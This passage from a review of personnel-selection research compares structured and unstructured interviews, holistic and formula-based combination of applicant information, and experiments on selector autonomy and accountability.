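The size of the advantage over unstructured interviews also depends on which studies are included. Structured interviews lead by .10 in the 1994 data, after correction for unreliable ratings only, and by .27 in the newer collection. The overall figures of .42 for structured and .19 for unstructured interviews therefore average a modest gap and a large one.

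### The dispute over the corrections

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, challenged the case against correcting concurrent studies for range restriction. They offered evidence against the claim that earlier hiring on other grounds barely narrows the range of scores. Sackett and colleagues replied in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* that they favour correcting whenever a researcher has the information to do it. Researchers conducting a meta-analysis usually lack that information, because the original studies seldom say how the employer chose its workers.

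The argument is mostly about what to do when U is unknown. Making no correction gives an estimate that is probably a little too low, while borrowing U from the few studies that report it may give one that is much too high. Sackett and colleagues tested how much their choice could matter by assuming that employers had hired one applicant in 20 using a method that correlated .50 with the interview, and that job performance ratings had a reliability of only .52. Under these assumptions, the estimated correlation with job performance rose from .42 to .48 for structured interviews and from .19 to .22 for unstructured ones.

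*Validity of constructed‐response situational judgement tests in health professions education*, a review of written judgement tests for admission to health courses, reports that Sackett's side would raise raw correlations by 0% to 30% and their critics by 30% to more than 70%. Averaged over both collections, the raw correlations are .32 for structured interviews and .13 for unstructured ones. Adding 70% to each gives .54 and .22. Raising both by the same percentage can't change which is better or by what proportion, so the dispute matters more for how well interviews predict performance than for whether structure improves them.

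Correcting for the narrower range of scores among people who were hired matters a great deal for intelligence tests, which Schmidt and Hunter treated as the standard for judging every other method. They put the correlation between intelligence scores and job performance at .51, but Hunter had no applicant scores for the data behind that figure. He pooled workers from many different jobs to estimate how widely applicants varied, and estimated that the standard deviation of applicants' scores was 1.5 times that of hired workers' scores. A later set of 264 similar studies gave a ratio of 1.06.

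The raw correlations have also fallen, which no correction explains. The older studies that Sackett and colleagues combined average .24. In *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*, Sackett and a different group of colleagues combined only studies from this century, covering 153 samples and 40,740 people, and found an average raw correlation of .16. Dividing that by the square root of .60 gives about .21.

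A larger synthesis followed in the *Journal of Business and Psychology* in 2026, with more than 200 recent samples and over 109,000 workers. *Intelligence tests are a weaker predictor of job performance than long believed* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the synthesis's estimate of how well these tests predict performance is less than half the historical benchmark in textbooks. If that benchmark is the .51 from 1998, the new estimate is below .26. The researchers who conducted the synthesis recommend using a broader mix of assessments rather than an ability test alone.

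*In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025) argues for continuing to use cognitive tests in hiring and admissions. One of its six authors, In-Sue Oh, led the 2023 critique. Employers can act without settling this dispute, because even a validity of .21 is slightly above the estimate for an unstructured interview, and a test takes much less of a manager's time.

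### Does structure matter less than these figures suggest?

Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt (2013) had earlier challenged the advantage of structure more directly. In *Rethinking the Validity of Interviews for Employment Decision Making*, they went back to the 1994 data and made two changes.

Their first change was to correct for indirect range restriction, which arises when employers choose people on something other than the interview score alone. This selection narrows the range of people's real qualities but doesn't reduce the random error in their interview scores. If an interview contains a lot of random error, the scores still vary even when the people selected are much alike. A researcher who looks only at the scores will underestimate how much the range has narrowed, especially for less reliable interviews.

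Unstructured interviews are less reliable than structured ones, with an estimated reliability among applicants of .71 against .84. Oh and colleagues assumed that, for both types, the spread of scores among people hired was .68 of the spread among applicants. After allowing for random error, they calculated that the equivalent ratio for the underlying qualities was .60 for structured interviews and .49 for unstructured ones. They therefore corrected the correlation with job performance much more for unstructured interviews, and the corrected average was .56 for both types.

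They also adjusted for publication bias, the tendency for weak results to go unpublished. If no results are missing, a plot of the studies should show small studies spread roughly evenly on both sides of the average. The plot for structured interviews was lopsided. The trim and fill method added 19 hypothetical studies with weak results to balance it, which lowered the estimate from .56 to .45. The plot for unstructured interviews needed no additions, so their estimate stayed at .56, making them the better predictor on these figures.

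Sackett and colleagues' later objection applies to the first change. The .68 comes from the same 14 studies, and Oh and colleagues themselves say that most of the data came from concurrent studies or from interviewers who could see other test scores. Sackett and colleagues calculate that selecting on some other basis would shrink the spread to .68 only in an extreme case, for example if the other method correlated .80 with the interview and the employer hired one applicant in ten.

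The adjustment for publication bias, made before any correction for range, lowers the average for structured interviews from .27 to .20 and leaves unstructured interviews at .19. So if the missing studies are real, structure has almost no advantage in the 1994 data. But trim and fill assumes that a lopsided plot means missing results, and there are other explanations. For instance, small studies may have stronger results because researchers ran those interviews more carefully. Oh and colleagues cite the statistician Sue Duval's advice to treat the method as a check on how fragile a result is. The newer collection by Huffcutt and colleagues shares only 10 of its 91 studies with the 1994 data and shows a much larger gap. The case for structure therefore still holds, but the size of its advantage is less certain than .42 against .19 implies.

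Oh and colleagues report that Schmidt and Zimmerman (2004) reanalysed the 1994 data and concluded that structured interviews probably predict job performance better than unstructured ones because they are more reliable. If so, an employer can get the same benefit by averaging the scores from several unstructured interviews. Three or four, each by a different person, had about the same validity as one structured interview.

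Holding the interviews separately matters. McDaniel and colleagues found that when two people rate the same interview, their ratings correlate about .81 on average. In 41 results where two people interviewed the same applicant separately, the average was .52. The difference suggests that applicants perform differently from one interview to the next, for example by explaining a project clearly on Monday and badly on Thursday. Averaging the ratings of a three-person panel can even out disagreements among its members, but it can't correct for the applicant having a bad day. This may be one reason panel interviews did no better than individual ones in the 1994 data (.32 and .43 respectively).

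Averaging several gut feelings is a mechanical combination. If the interviewers instead talk until they agree, their ratings are no longer independent. Schmidt and Zimmerman's result therefore gives gut feeling limited support, as a cue that several people supply separately. Collecting several ratings also takes three or four times as much interviewing time for each applicant, while an employer has to write a set of structured questions only once.

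### The same information, combined in two ways

Kuncel and colleagues (2013) tested the other step, combining the information. They gathered 17 studies in which people judged applicants holistically and a formula made predictions from the same information, and compared both sets of predictions with later results at work or in education.

The average validity for predicting job performance was .44 for mechanical combination and .28 for holistic combination. The people judging holistically included experts who knew the job and the organisation well. Mechanical combination also better predicted other outcomes, including training performance and university grades.

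Kuncel and colleagues describe the difference as an improvement in prediction of more than 50%, since the correlation of .44 for a formula is 57% larger than the .28 for holistic combination. The average gain from selection grows by the same proportion. When an employer hires the top tenth of applicants, the average hire performs .49 standard deviations above the applicant mean with holistic combination and .77 above it with a formula.

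A 50% improvement in prediction produces less than a 50% increase in good hires. If half of all applicants would perform above the pool's average and the employer hired the top tenth, about 69% of those chosen holistically would be above average, compared with about 80% of those chosen by formula. If the employer took two random applicants and picked the one with the higher prediction, it would choose the better performer 59% of the time holistically and 65% of the time by formula.

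Not all of the 17 studies measured job performance, so the .44 and .28 come from only a few samples. Still, this comparison avoids much of the trouble with the interview figures, because both methods use the same facts about the same people and are checked against the same supervisors' ratings. Correcting for unreliable ratings raises both figures by the same percentage, so it can't create the gap between them.

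### The Israeli army interviews

One of the earliest tests of structured judgement also included a gut feeling at the end. In 1956, during his service in the Israeli army, Kahneman had to improve its interviews of recruits. Interviewers had been giving each recruit an overall rating, which predicted later success poorly.

Kahneman replaced the overall rating with separate scores on six traits. MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* lists them as sense of duty, sociability, energy, punctuality, independent thought and what the army then called "masculine pride". Interviewers had to score one trait at a time, using questions about the recruit's past life, and leave the prediction to a formula that averaged the scores.

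In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman recalls that the interviewers hated the procedure, and that one complained he was turning them into robots. As a compromise, he asked them to complete the six ratings, then close their eyes, imagine the recruit as a soldier and give a score from 1 to 5.

The simple average of the six traits predicted soldiers' performance more accurately than the old overall ratings had. Kahneman describes the change as a move from useless to moderately useful. He was surprised that the closed-eyes score predicted performance about as well as the average did. Combining the two gave the best prediction.

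The accounts don't give the correlations, so nobody can compare the result with the .42 or the .19. The new procedure also differed from the old one in several ways, with different questions, more facts and separate scores. The result shows that an overall impression can be useful when it comes after the separate ratings, but not how much of that usefulness came from the delay, because the army didn't also try the new questions with the impression first.

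The army also didn't let the final impression overrule the trait scores. It counted the impression as one more cue, which is mechanical synthesis.

More than 60 years later, Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony turned the idea into a general procedure for business decisions, the Mediating Assessments Protocol. Decision makers first list the few qualities that matter, then rate each one separately, using only evidence about that quality. They discuss the overall decision only after they have all the ratings, unless they find something that rules an option out, such as accounting fraud.

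Their main example is a board considering an acquisition. The team investigating the target company ends each chapter of its report with a rating of how strongly that chapter's evidence favours the deal. The board goes through the chapters in order, agreeing or changing each rating, and saves general opinions about the deal for the end. A venture capital firm that adopted the procedure also banned summary narratives giving the rationale for an investment until its committee had reviewed every rating. It stopped describing founders as "strong", because people interpreted the word differently, and began ranking each new founder against a list of founders it already knew.

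The firm's staff had to support each rating with evidence, but that ban stopped them from writing a persuasive case for the whole investment before they had looked at the parts. Written reasons could therefore either record a judgement made in parts or push people towards a conclusion they have already reached, depending on when people write them.

The protocol leaves the final decision to the selector instead of combining the ratings mechanically. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony advise against giving the ratings explicit weights, because executives reject anything that leaves no room for intuition. In the earlier example of five candidates, a selector using the protocol would see candidate 5's higher scores before stating a preference, but she could still hire candidate 2. Kuncel and colleagues' results suggest that this freedom makes selection less accurate. The advice may still be sensible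 if managers would otherwise refuse any structure, but that is a judgement about managers, not a finding about accuracy. There is little evidence for the protocol itself. Members of the venture capital firm said that it saved time and improved several decisions, but any measurable effect on returns would take years to appear.

### Why structure works, and whether reasons are part of it

The studies leave open several possible reasons why structured interviews predict job performance better. Schmidt and Zimmerman propose that they are more reliable. Structured interviews might also ask better questions. In the 1994 data, interviews about what applicants would do in specific work situations had an average validity of .50, compared with .39 for other job-related interviews and .29 for psychologists' interviews about personal traits. But every situational interview was structured and most of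 the psychologists' interviews weren't, so the effects of the questions and the format are hard to separate. Rating each quality separately might also keep an early impression from influencing later judgements, as Kahneman believed, or the benefit might come from adding up the ratings.

A validation study compares whole procedures, usually at different employers with different jobs and supervisors. An employer that designs a structured interview may also train its interviewers better and rate its staff more carefully, and both would raise the measured validity.

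Having to give reasons could be another factor. Interviewers who score answers against written benchmarks can explain their scores more easily than interviewers who go by feel, and some employers ask them to take notes or defend their ratings. But McDaniel and colleagues sorted interviews by content, format, number of interviewers and access to test scores, not by whether interviewers had to justify their ratings. Sackett and colleagues compared only structured with unstructured interviews. Their averages therefore don't show whether interviewers who gave reasons did better or worse than the rest.

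A direct test would have an employer use the same questions throughout, pick at random which interviewers must justify their ratings, and track the hires' job performance. If requiring reasons raised the correlation between ratings and performance from .35 to .42, a researcher would need about 2,300 hires in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The studies behind the 1998 figure for structured interviews averaged 85 people each.

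## Experiments on interview impressions, structured tools and formulas

A field test of two ways of hiring may need thousands of hires, while a laboratory experiment needs only a few hundred participants. The participants can judge real applicants whose later results the researchers already know. But they have little at stake, and many have never hired anybody.

### What an interview adds

In *Belief in the Unstructured Interview* (2013), Jason Dana, Robyn Dawes and Nathanial Peterson had students predict the semester grades of two fellow students. The predictors saw background information about both, including past grades, which predict future grades well. They also interviewed one of the two.

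In some interviews, the interviewee's answers did not depend on what the questions meant. The interviewer could ask only questions with two possible answers, and the interviewee chose between them using the first letters of the question's last two words. If both letters came from the same half of the alphabet, the interviewee said yes, and otherwise no. Under this rule, the answer to "Do you like maths?" is always yes, and the answer to "Do you enjoy studying?" is always no.

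No interviewer noticed that the answers were random. Those who had heard random answers felt that they had got to know the other student at least as well as those who had heard honest ones. Interviewing also made the students' predictions less accurate than when they had only read about the person. Watching a random interview instead of conducting it did little to stop people making sense of the answers. People told Dana and colleagues that they would rather have a random interview than none before making a prediction.

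Dana and colleagues think that people can build a story out of almost any set of answers, and that useless information dilutes useful information. The evidence for dilution is mixed. In 2021 Highhouse and colleagues reported that they could not replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction. The students' predictions got worse whatever the reason, but uncertainty about the reason makes it harder to say when the same thing would happen elsewhere.

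Interviews were also unlikely to help much in this test, because past and future grades measure nearly the same thing. Employers seldom have an equally good predictor, such as an applicant's record in the same job. However, interviewers felt just as strongly that they had learned something when there was nothing to learn, and that finding does carry over to hiring.

In *Overconfidence in Personnel Selection* (2016), Edgar Kausel, Satoris Culbertson and Hector Madrid studied confidence among people who make hiring decisions. Some predicted job performance from standardised test scores alone, and others also had ratings from unstructured interviews. Overconfidence is the gap between how often people expect to be right and how often they are. A manager who feels 80% sure on average and is right 60% of the time is overconfident by 20 points.

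The interview ratings didn't help the professionals predict better, but those who had them were more overconfident. The professionals never met the applicants and saw the interview only as a number, so personal chemistry can't explain their extra confidence, which apparently came from having one more piece of evidence. In a separate betting competition, the more overconfident students won less money.

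Selectors who are asked to defend their choices will express some of this confidence. An employer who takes it as a sign of a good decision will overestimate how useful the interview was.

### Giving selectors criteria and score sheets

In *Increasing systematicity leads to better selection decisions*, Bäckström and Björklund (2017), psychologists at Lund University in Sweden, gave selectors tools for using information better. They wrote CVs for 12 invented applicants for a supervisor's job at a furniture store and asked participants, mostly students, to choose the best four. All 12 looked about equally capable, but the best four were strong in skills that matter for the job, such as coaching staff and coping with stress, and weaker in less relevant ones, such as administration. The worst four had the reverse pattern.

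Some participants saw only a short job advertisement, while others read a full description. Some also did a job analysis, rating how important each of 32 skills and activities was for the job. In the most structured version, participants then scored every applicant on six criteria while reading the CVs, and the software showed each applicant's average. Choosing four applicants at random would give an average quality of 2, and choosing the right four would give 3.

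| What participants had | Experiment 1 (256 people) | Experiment 2 (144 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement | 2.13 | – |
| Job description | 2.24 | 2.18 |
| Job description and job analysis | – | 2.29 |
| Job description, job analysis and scoring | 2.40 | – |
| All of these and a warning against careless work | – | 2.53 |

Each tool helped a little. Even with all of them, participants got only 40% of the way from a random choice to a perfect one, or 53% with the warning.

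The experiment also favoured the tools more than real hiring would. The six criteria on the scoring screen were the ones Bäckström and Björklund had used to decide who the best applicants were. An employer doesn't know the right criteria in advance and may choose the wrong ones. In lens model terms, the software provided most of what was needed for a high G (a good match between the selector's weights and the best ones), and the experiment tested how well people then applied the criteria.

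Participants didn't apply the scoring tool very strictly. In the first experiment, they could rate an applicant highly, see the average on the screen and still choose somebody else. Those who stuck more closely to their own ratings tended to choose better applicants, although the correlation was weak (.21). Participants with the tool spent about 19 minutes on the CVs, compared with 11 for those without it, and the extra time accounted for part of their advantage.

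Wolgast, Bäckström and Björklund (2017), in *Tools for fairness*, used similar software to study favouritism towards one's own group. Their 249 participants, all Swedish students, chose four of 12 male applicants for a job as sales manager. Photographs showed that eight were Swedes and four came from the Middle East. The Middle Eastern applicants were the best qualified in one version and the worst qualified in the other.

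Participants with the tools chose better applicants in both versions, by about 0.7 standard deviations. When the Swedes were better qualified, the tools correctly reduced the number of Middle Eastern applicants chosen. When the Middle Eastern applicants were the best, the tools hardly changed how many of them were chosen. On average, participants gave them 47% of the four places, when they should have been given all four.

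Prejudice may not explain all of the shortfall. In that version every applicant with average qualifications was a Swede, so a participant who mistook an average CV for a good one always chose a Swede.

Wolgast and colleagues then repeated the harder version with 104 new students. They told everyone that the task would take at least 30 minutes and that anyone who did it carelessly would have to repeat it. Participants with the tools now gave Middle Eastern applicants 56% of the places, compared with 46% for those without. Their choices also followed their own ratings more closely, with a correlation of .52, up from .41 for the same version in the first experiment.

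The warning resembles process accountability, since participants expected someone to check how well they had worked. Wolgast and colleagues conclude that structure reduces discrimination when people use it carefully. That is plausible, but everyone in the second experiment got the warning, so its effect can be judged only by comparing them with the different students in the first experiment.

By a rough calculation from the published averages, the warned students chose better applicants than the unwarned ones by about the same amount with and without the tools. So the prospect of a check may improve selection by itself, perhaps because people read more carefully. But the number of Middle Eastern applicants chosen rose only among people who had the tools.

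### Where expert intuition did well

The Lund participants were mostly students, who had no experienced intuition to rely on. The experiment by Vincent and colleagues included 88 recruiters from companies that supply healthcare staff. Participants listened to ten pairs of recorded answers and picked the better one in each. The researchers told some participants to go with their first impression and others to ignore it and analyse the answers carefully. Guessing would score 5 out of 10 on average.

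| Average score out of 10 | Told to use gut feeling | Told to analyse |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 7.66 | 7.38 |
| Students | 6.40 | 7.17 |

When recruiters and students both used gut feeling, the recruiters did clearly better. Analysis helped the students but made no significant difference to the recruiters. Among recruiters using gut feeling, those with more than three years' experience scored 8.07, compared with 7.33 for the rest.

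Vincent and colleagues predicted that recruiters would do better with intuition than with analysis, but the data didn't support this. The analysis group had only 24 recruiters, so the true difference could be as much as a full point in favour of intuition or nearly half a point against it. The evidence that experienced recruiters do better is stronger, though people who are bad at recruiting may leave the job within three years, which would produce the same pattern even if nobody improved with experience.

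The participants who used "gut feeling" in this experiment were also quite well prepared. Every participant heard answers to the same structured question, knew which quality it was about, and had a definition of that quality. Even those told to use intuition rated themselves 5.6 out of 7 on having decided "in a logical and systematic way". Their task was different from that of an interviewer who chats with an applicant for half an hour and comes away with a good feeling.

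The result fits the view that experts can be good at rating a single thing. Recruiters in the experiment didn't have to weigh an answer against a test score and a work history, a task in which people are usually less accurate. And because the "better" answers were the ones other recruiters preferred, the experienced recruiters may partly have been recognising what their profession likes.

### How much say the selector has over the formula

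Marvin Neumann, Susan Niessen, Rob Meijer and others at the University of Groningen have studied how managers combine information about candidates. They accept that formulas predict better and ask why managers won't use them. One possible reason is that a formula leaves the manager no part in the decision, so they tested versions that keep the manager involved.

For *The effects of autonomy in mechanical prediction on perceived stakeholder perceptions*, Neumann, Niessen and colleagues (2022) recruited 269 people who had made hiring decisions through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant made 40 predictions of job performance from the same three cues: a cognitive ability score, a conscientiousness score and a rating from an unstructured interview. The researchers assigned each participant to one of four prediction methods.

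In the holistic group, participants weighed the cues in their heads. The fixed-formula group had to accept the predictions of a formula the researchers had chosen. Another group saw the same predictions and could adjust them. Each remaining participant set percentage weights for the three cues, and the resulting formula made every prediction.

| Method | Who set the weights | Could the participant change a prediction? | Average validity | Higher-rated applicant is better |
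|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic | Nobody | Yes | .16 | 55% |
| Adjustable formula | Researchers | Yes | .28 | 59% |
| Self-set weights | Participant | No | .31 | 60% |
| Fixed formula | Researchers | No | .36 | 62% |

The last column uses the same conversion as before, from validity to the chance of picking the better of two applicants.

The table gives a rough account of why the holistic group was less accurate. Self-set weights and the fixed formula are both applied with perfect consistency, so the .05 gap between them comes from the researchers having chosen better weights. Holistic judgement was a further .15 less accurate than self-set weights. If the holistic participants held much the same views about the cues as those who wrote their weights down, this larger loss, about three-quarters of the total, came from applying those views inconsistently. Some of it may instead come from people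 weighting cues differently from how they would say they do, which the averages can't separate from inconsistency.

Participants who could adjust a good formula's results for each applicant were slightly less accurate than participants who followed a weaker formula they had set themselves before seeing any applicants. Changing individual results reduced accuracy more than choosing the formula did.

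These figures are averages over many participants but only 40 applicants. The fixed formula's .36 is a single correlation across those 40, so the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from about .05 to .60. The order of the four methods is more reliable than the figures, since all four used the same applicants' scores. The fixed formula ranked above self-set weights, but that could reverse if a company imposed a poor formula on managers who knew the job well.

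Neumann and colleagues also asked participants how they thought others would see them if they used their method. The question draws on the idea of the threat of technological unemployment, the fear that a manager who relies on a formula will look replaceable. Participants expected to appear much more in control (a difference of 0.96 standard deviations) and more competent (0.77) with methods that left them some freedom than with the fixed formula. Their fear of looking replaceable hardly differed between the methods.

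Having some freedom with the formula made people feel considerably better about it, but their willingness to use it rose by only 0.28 of a standard deviation, and the range of uncertainty extended down to zero. A randomly chosen person from the groups with some freedom would be more willing to use the formula than one from the fixed-formula group about 58% of the time.

In the summary of his dissertation, Neumann is more positive, concluding from three studies that people with some autonomy viewed formulas more favourably and made better decisions. In the 2022 experiment, their decisions were better than holistic ones but worse than the fixed formula's. Offering managers autonomy is therefore an improvement, from .16 to .31, if they would otherwise ignore a fixed formula. If they would follow it, letting them choose the weights loses a little accuracy in exchange for their goodwill.

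### Teaching people why formulas work

Another way to get people to use a formula is to explain it. In *Education Increases Decision-Rule Use*, Neumann, Hengeveld and colleagues (2021) showed some of their 171 participants, mostly students, a short video on why combining information by a rule improves predictions. Participants then predicted people's performance with a rule available, and again a month later.

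Straight after watching the video, people departed from the rule less and predicted more accurately, but a month later the gain in accuracy had gone. In 1986, Hal Arkes and colleagues found that people who learned that a rule was more valid used it more and predicted better. Arkes's team simulated the data so that nobody could beat the rule, whereas the Groningen researchers used real data.

Some participants also earned money for accurate predictions, a small-scale version of outcome accountability. In earlier experiments, such payments had made people stray from a good rule, probably because people who want to do well try harder and so add their own judgement to the rule's prediction. In the Groningen experiment, payment made people follow the rule slightly more. The researchers had expected payment to help mainly those who had seen the video, but found no evidence for that.

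The evidence on incentives is mixed, but it at least shows that selectors who care about the result won't necessarily choose the method that gives the best result. They also have to believe that the method works, and according to this experiment they may need to be reminded that it does.

### The airline ticket experiment

In 2026 the *International Journal of Selection and Assessment* published an experiment that combined the two kinds of freedom. The Russian newspaper report *Опыт уступил алгоритму* ("Experience gave way to the algorithm", Kommersant, 2026) says that 261 students and 269 hiring professionals assessed 30 real applicants for a job selling airline tickets. They saw each applicant's scores for cognitive ability and conscientiousness and an interview rating. The researchers compared the participants' predictions with the ratings that managers gave the same people three months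 after hiring them.

Some participants had help from an "algorithm". Before starting, they divided 100 points among the three cues according to how much each should count. The program then calculated a score for each applicant, which participants could accept or replace with their own.

This algorithm is a weighted sum of an applicant's scores, with weights set by the recruiter. It wasn't trained on past hires or given any other criteria for a good ticket seller. If a recruiter gives 40 points to the ability test, 20 to conscientiousness and 40 to the interview, and an applicant scores 5, 5 and 3, the program computes 0.4 × 5 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.4 × 3 and shows 4.2. Kommersant calls the algorithm AI, but the experiment's result can't be applied to machine-learning systems or chatbots that advise recruiters, because those add judgements that didn't come from the recruiter.

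Of the students who had this help, 71% were more accurate than the average professional working without it. If accuracy is normally distributed and has the same spread in both groups, the gap is about 0.55 standard deviations, and a randomly chosen student with help would be more accurate than a randomly chosen professional without it about 65% of the time.

But the headline result compares two groups that differ in both experience and help. The weighted sum improved accuracy only slightly among both students and professionals, so it probably accounts for a modest part of the 0.55. Without help, the students may have been at least as accurate as the professionals. That would fit the poor record of experienced selectors on this kind of task, though it could also be because students are used to working carefully through tests on a screen.

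Participants often replaced the calculated score with their own. The researchers calculated that participants would have predicted more accurately if they had always accepted the calculated score. The 2022 experiment supports the same conclusion. Scores based on people's own weights were more accurate than their case-by-case judgements, so overriding the scores reduced accuracy.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that experienced forecasters relied less than lay people on advice from an algorithm, which made them less accurate. In the airline experiment, however, both students and professionals often overrode the score.

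Three months is a short time to judge someone's work. Unreliable ratings and range restriction probably also affect these results, as they do validation studies, but neither obviously favours one method over another.

### Were the professionals the same 269 people?

The 2026 experiment included 269 professionals, the same as the number of participants in the 2022 Groningen experiment, and both groups predicted performance from the same three kinds of cue.

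However, the 2022 participants made 40 predictions each, while the 2026 participants assessed 30 applicants. The 2022 experiment also had no group that both set its own weights and could override the result. The published descriptions don't show whether the researchers reused old data in a new analysis or ran a new experiment that happened to end with the same number of people.

If the groups are the same, the two results are largely one result and shouldn't be counted twice. The "professionals" whom students outperformed would also be online workers with some hiring experience, which could mean anyone from an office manager who once recruited an assistant to a full-time recruiter.

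### Weights as reasons

Overriding the formula was almost bound to do harm in both experiments, because participants had only three numbers about each applicant and the formula already used all three. There were no broken legs (rare, decisive facts outside the formula) to find, so an override could only mean weighing the same numbers differently from one applicant to the next. The experiments therefore show the harm done by inconsistent overrides but can't show the value of informed ones. A recruiter who has read the whole file and spoken to the applicant has more chances to find a good reason to depart from the formula, but also more information to misinterpret.

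Setting weights in advance is also a way of giving reasons. A recruiter who gives the interview 40 points states how much it matters to her before she knows which candidates this will favour. Her manager can ask why she chose that weight and check every later decision against it.

With only the three cues used in these experiments, the selector who prefers candidate 2 to candidate 5 would have to put about 70 of her 100 points on the interview and split the rest evenly between the other two cues. If she doesn't believe that interviews matter that much, she has learned that her preference doesn't come from the reasons she would give for it.

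Reasons written this way are precise but not very persuasive, and selectors tend to prefer prose. Niessen, Kausel and Neumann tested that preference in a preregistered prediction experiment, presenting some information about the people being assessed as narrative and some as numbers. Participants found narrative more informative, were more willing to use it and gave it somewhat more weight. But their predictions were about as accurate with either format, and narrative did not make them more confident.

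The researchers also varied who turned the information into numbers. When participants did it themselves, they felt more autonomy and were more willing to use the method than when somebody else did. They gave the numbers the same weight either way. An employer could therefore let interviewers score their own notes before a formula combines the scores. This could make interviewers somewhat more willing to accept the method without leading them to give their own ratings too much weight.

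Putting more weight on narrative didn't make predictions worse in this experiment, which is mildly reassuring for employers who want written reasons. However, the participants were reading information to make a prediction, whereas a selector who writes a paragraph to defend a choice already has a favourite and can choose which facts to include. If the weights are fixed in advance, she can still prefer someone other than the highest-scoring candidate, but anyone who checks can see that her preference differs from her stated criteria.

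## Accountability experiments on judgement in general

A selector who knows that somebody will check her decisions may think differently while she is judging. Psychologists have studied the effect of accountability for more than 40 years, mostly with students and with tasks unrelated to hiring. People who expected to explain themselves judged better in some experiments, worse in some, and no differently in others.

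### When people question their own reasoning

In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research and concluded that only a few forms of accountability make people examine their own reasoning. People must know before they form an opinion that they will have to explain it, and they must not know what their audience thinks. The audience must care about how they reached the judgement rather than want a particular answer. It also helps if the audience is well informed and has a good reason to ask.

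Philip Tetlock, one of the two reviewers, told Government Executive (2017) that people also need to respect the audience and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. He added that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement.

His explanation is that people want approval and also want to save mental effort. If they know what their audience thinks, they can easily win approval by agreeing. If they have already made a choice, they can defend it without reconsidering it. If they can do neither, they have to imagine the objections a stranger might raise and test their reasoning against them.

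Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their views on affirmative action, university tuition fees, a nuclear weapons freeze and capital punishment. Some answered anonymously. The others expected to justify their views in a recorded conversation with another participant, whose views were liberal, conservative or unknown. Some wrote down their thoughts before they took a position and some afterwards.

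The researchers scored how complex the written thoughts were. Someone who wrote only that executions are barbaric scored 1. Someone torn between disgust at certain crimes and fear of executing an innocent person scored 3, and people who worked out when each concern should take priority scored higher.

People who knew the listener's politics moved their own views towards the listener's. People who didn't know and hadn't yet taken a position thought in more complex ways. Those who had already taken a position used their thinking to defend it.

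The people who took a position first also knew from the start that they would have to explain it. Telling people early that they must give reasons is therefore not enough if they commit to a view before thinking. The same applies to an interviewer who makes up her mind in the first five minutes, even if her employer told her weeks earlier that she would have to write a justification.

Complex thinking isn't necessarily accurate, and opinions on capital punishment can't be scored for accuracy. Some of Tetlock's other experiments come closer to testing it. People usually give too much weight to whatever they learn first about a case. Expecting to justify their judgement reduced this tendency, but only if they knew they would have to before they saw the evidence. People who expected to justify themselves were also less overconfident when they predicted how others would answer a personality questionnaire.

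Reducing the effect of first impressions should improve both parts of the lens model that a selector controls. Her weights would be closer to the best ones (a higher G), because a fact's importance doesn't depend on when she heard it. She would also weight facts more consistently across candidates (a higher Rs), because the facts she hears first differ from one candidate to the next.

Thinking harder can also make judgement worse. Tetlock and Boettger found in 1989 that irrelevant details weakened the influence of relevant ones more when people were accountable for their judgements, though later evidence is mixed. A recruiter who wants to show that she has considered everything may give weight to an applicant's hobbies.

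### Pleasing the audience and defending the choice

Having to explain a judgement to people whose wishes are known can distort it, even when nobody intends this. *Hour of Judgment* (Sluga, 2021), a doctoral dissertation on accountability, gives the example of managers, who tend to rate their staff higher when they have to explain the ratings to those staff, who want high ones. Validation studies depend on such ratings to measure job performance, so this pressure also makes it harder to tell which selection methods work.

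A recruiter who has to justify her shortlist to a department head with well-known preferences will probably apply those preferences. This may make her ratings more consistent, but she will weigh candidates' qualities only as well as he does. If he overrates confident talkers, having to give him reasons will make her overrate them more consistently.

Accountability can work differently when people have to defend an earlier choice. In a business simulation by Frederick Fox and Barry Staw, people with insecure jobs and a sceptical board put the most extra money into a failing policy. In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Staw found that people who had to justify how they decided put less extra money into a failing course of action than people who had to justify the result. However, Sluga notes that Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues later tried to replicate this finding and failed.

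The effect is plausible in hiring, where a manager who has defended a new recruit in writing may be slow to admit that the recruit is struggling. The 1989 experiment also suggests that few selectors would use a justification form to reconsider a choice they had already made.

### Answering for the method or for the result

The most influential comparison of process and outcome accountability is by Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates (1996). Their participants judged other people's attitudes, giving their answers as probabilities. Some expected to be evaluated on their method and others on their results.

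People accountable for their method gave better judgements than people accountable for results, but not necessarily much better than people accountable for nothing. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, point out that process accountability didn't improve overall accuracy in these experiments. It improved calibration in one and discrimination in another.

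Calibration means that things people call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination, in this statistical sense, means giving higher probabilities to things that turn out to be true than to things that don't. Suppose a recruiter gives three applicants a 90%, 80% and 70% chance of doing well, then lowers these to 70%, 65% and 60% after learning that she must explain herself. She may be better calibrated, but she still hires the same person, and only better discrimination would change that.

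Outcome accountability made people's judgements vary more for reasons unrelated to the facts. In the lens model, this lowers consistency (Rs). For the hypothetical recruiter described earlier, a fall in Rs from .75 to .65 would reduce accuracy from .34 to .29.

Siegel-Jacobs and Yates had two explanations. The first was that being judged on results is stressful, particularly when luck affects them, and stress narrows attention. The second was that being judged on results gives people no guidance, which they compared to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter. The stress explanation has little direct support. Sluga found only one study of process and outcome accountability that had measured stress, and its two groups were about equally stressed.

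Pressure for results can also make people abandon a good method because it sometimes fails. In *Contingencies*, another doctoral dissertation, de Langhe describes an experiment by Hal Arkes and colleagues in which participants saw three of a student's grades and judged whether the student had graduated with honours. The researchers gave them a simple rule based on the number of A grades and said it would be right 70% of the time. People whose evaluation and pay depended on accuracy departed from the rule more often and did worse.

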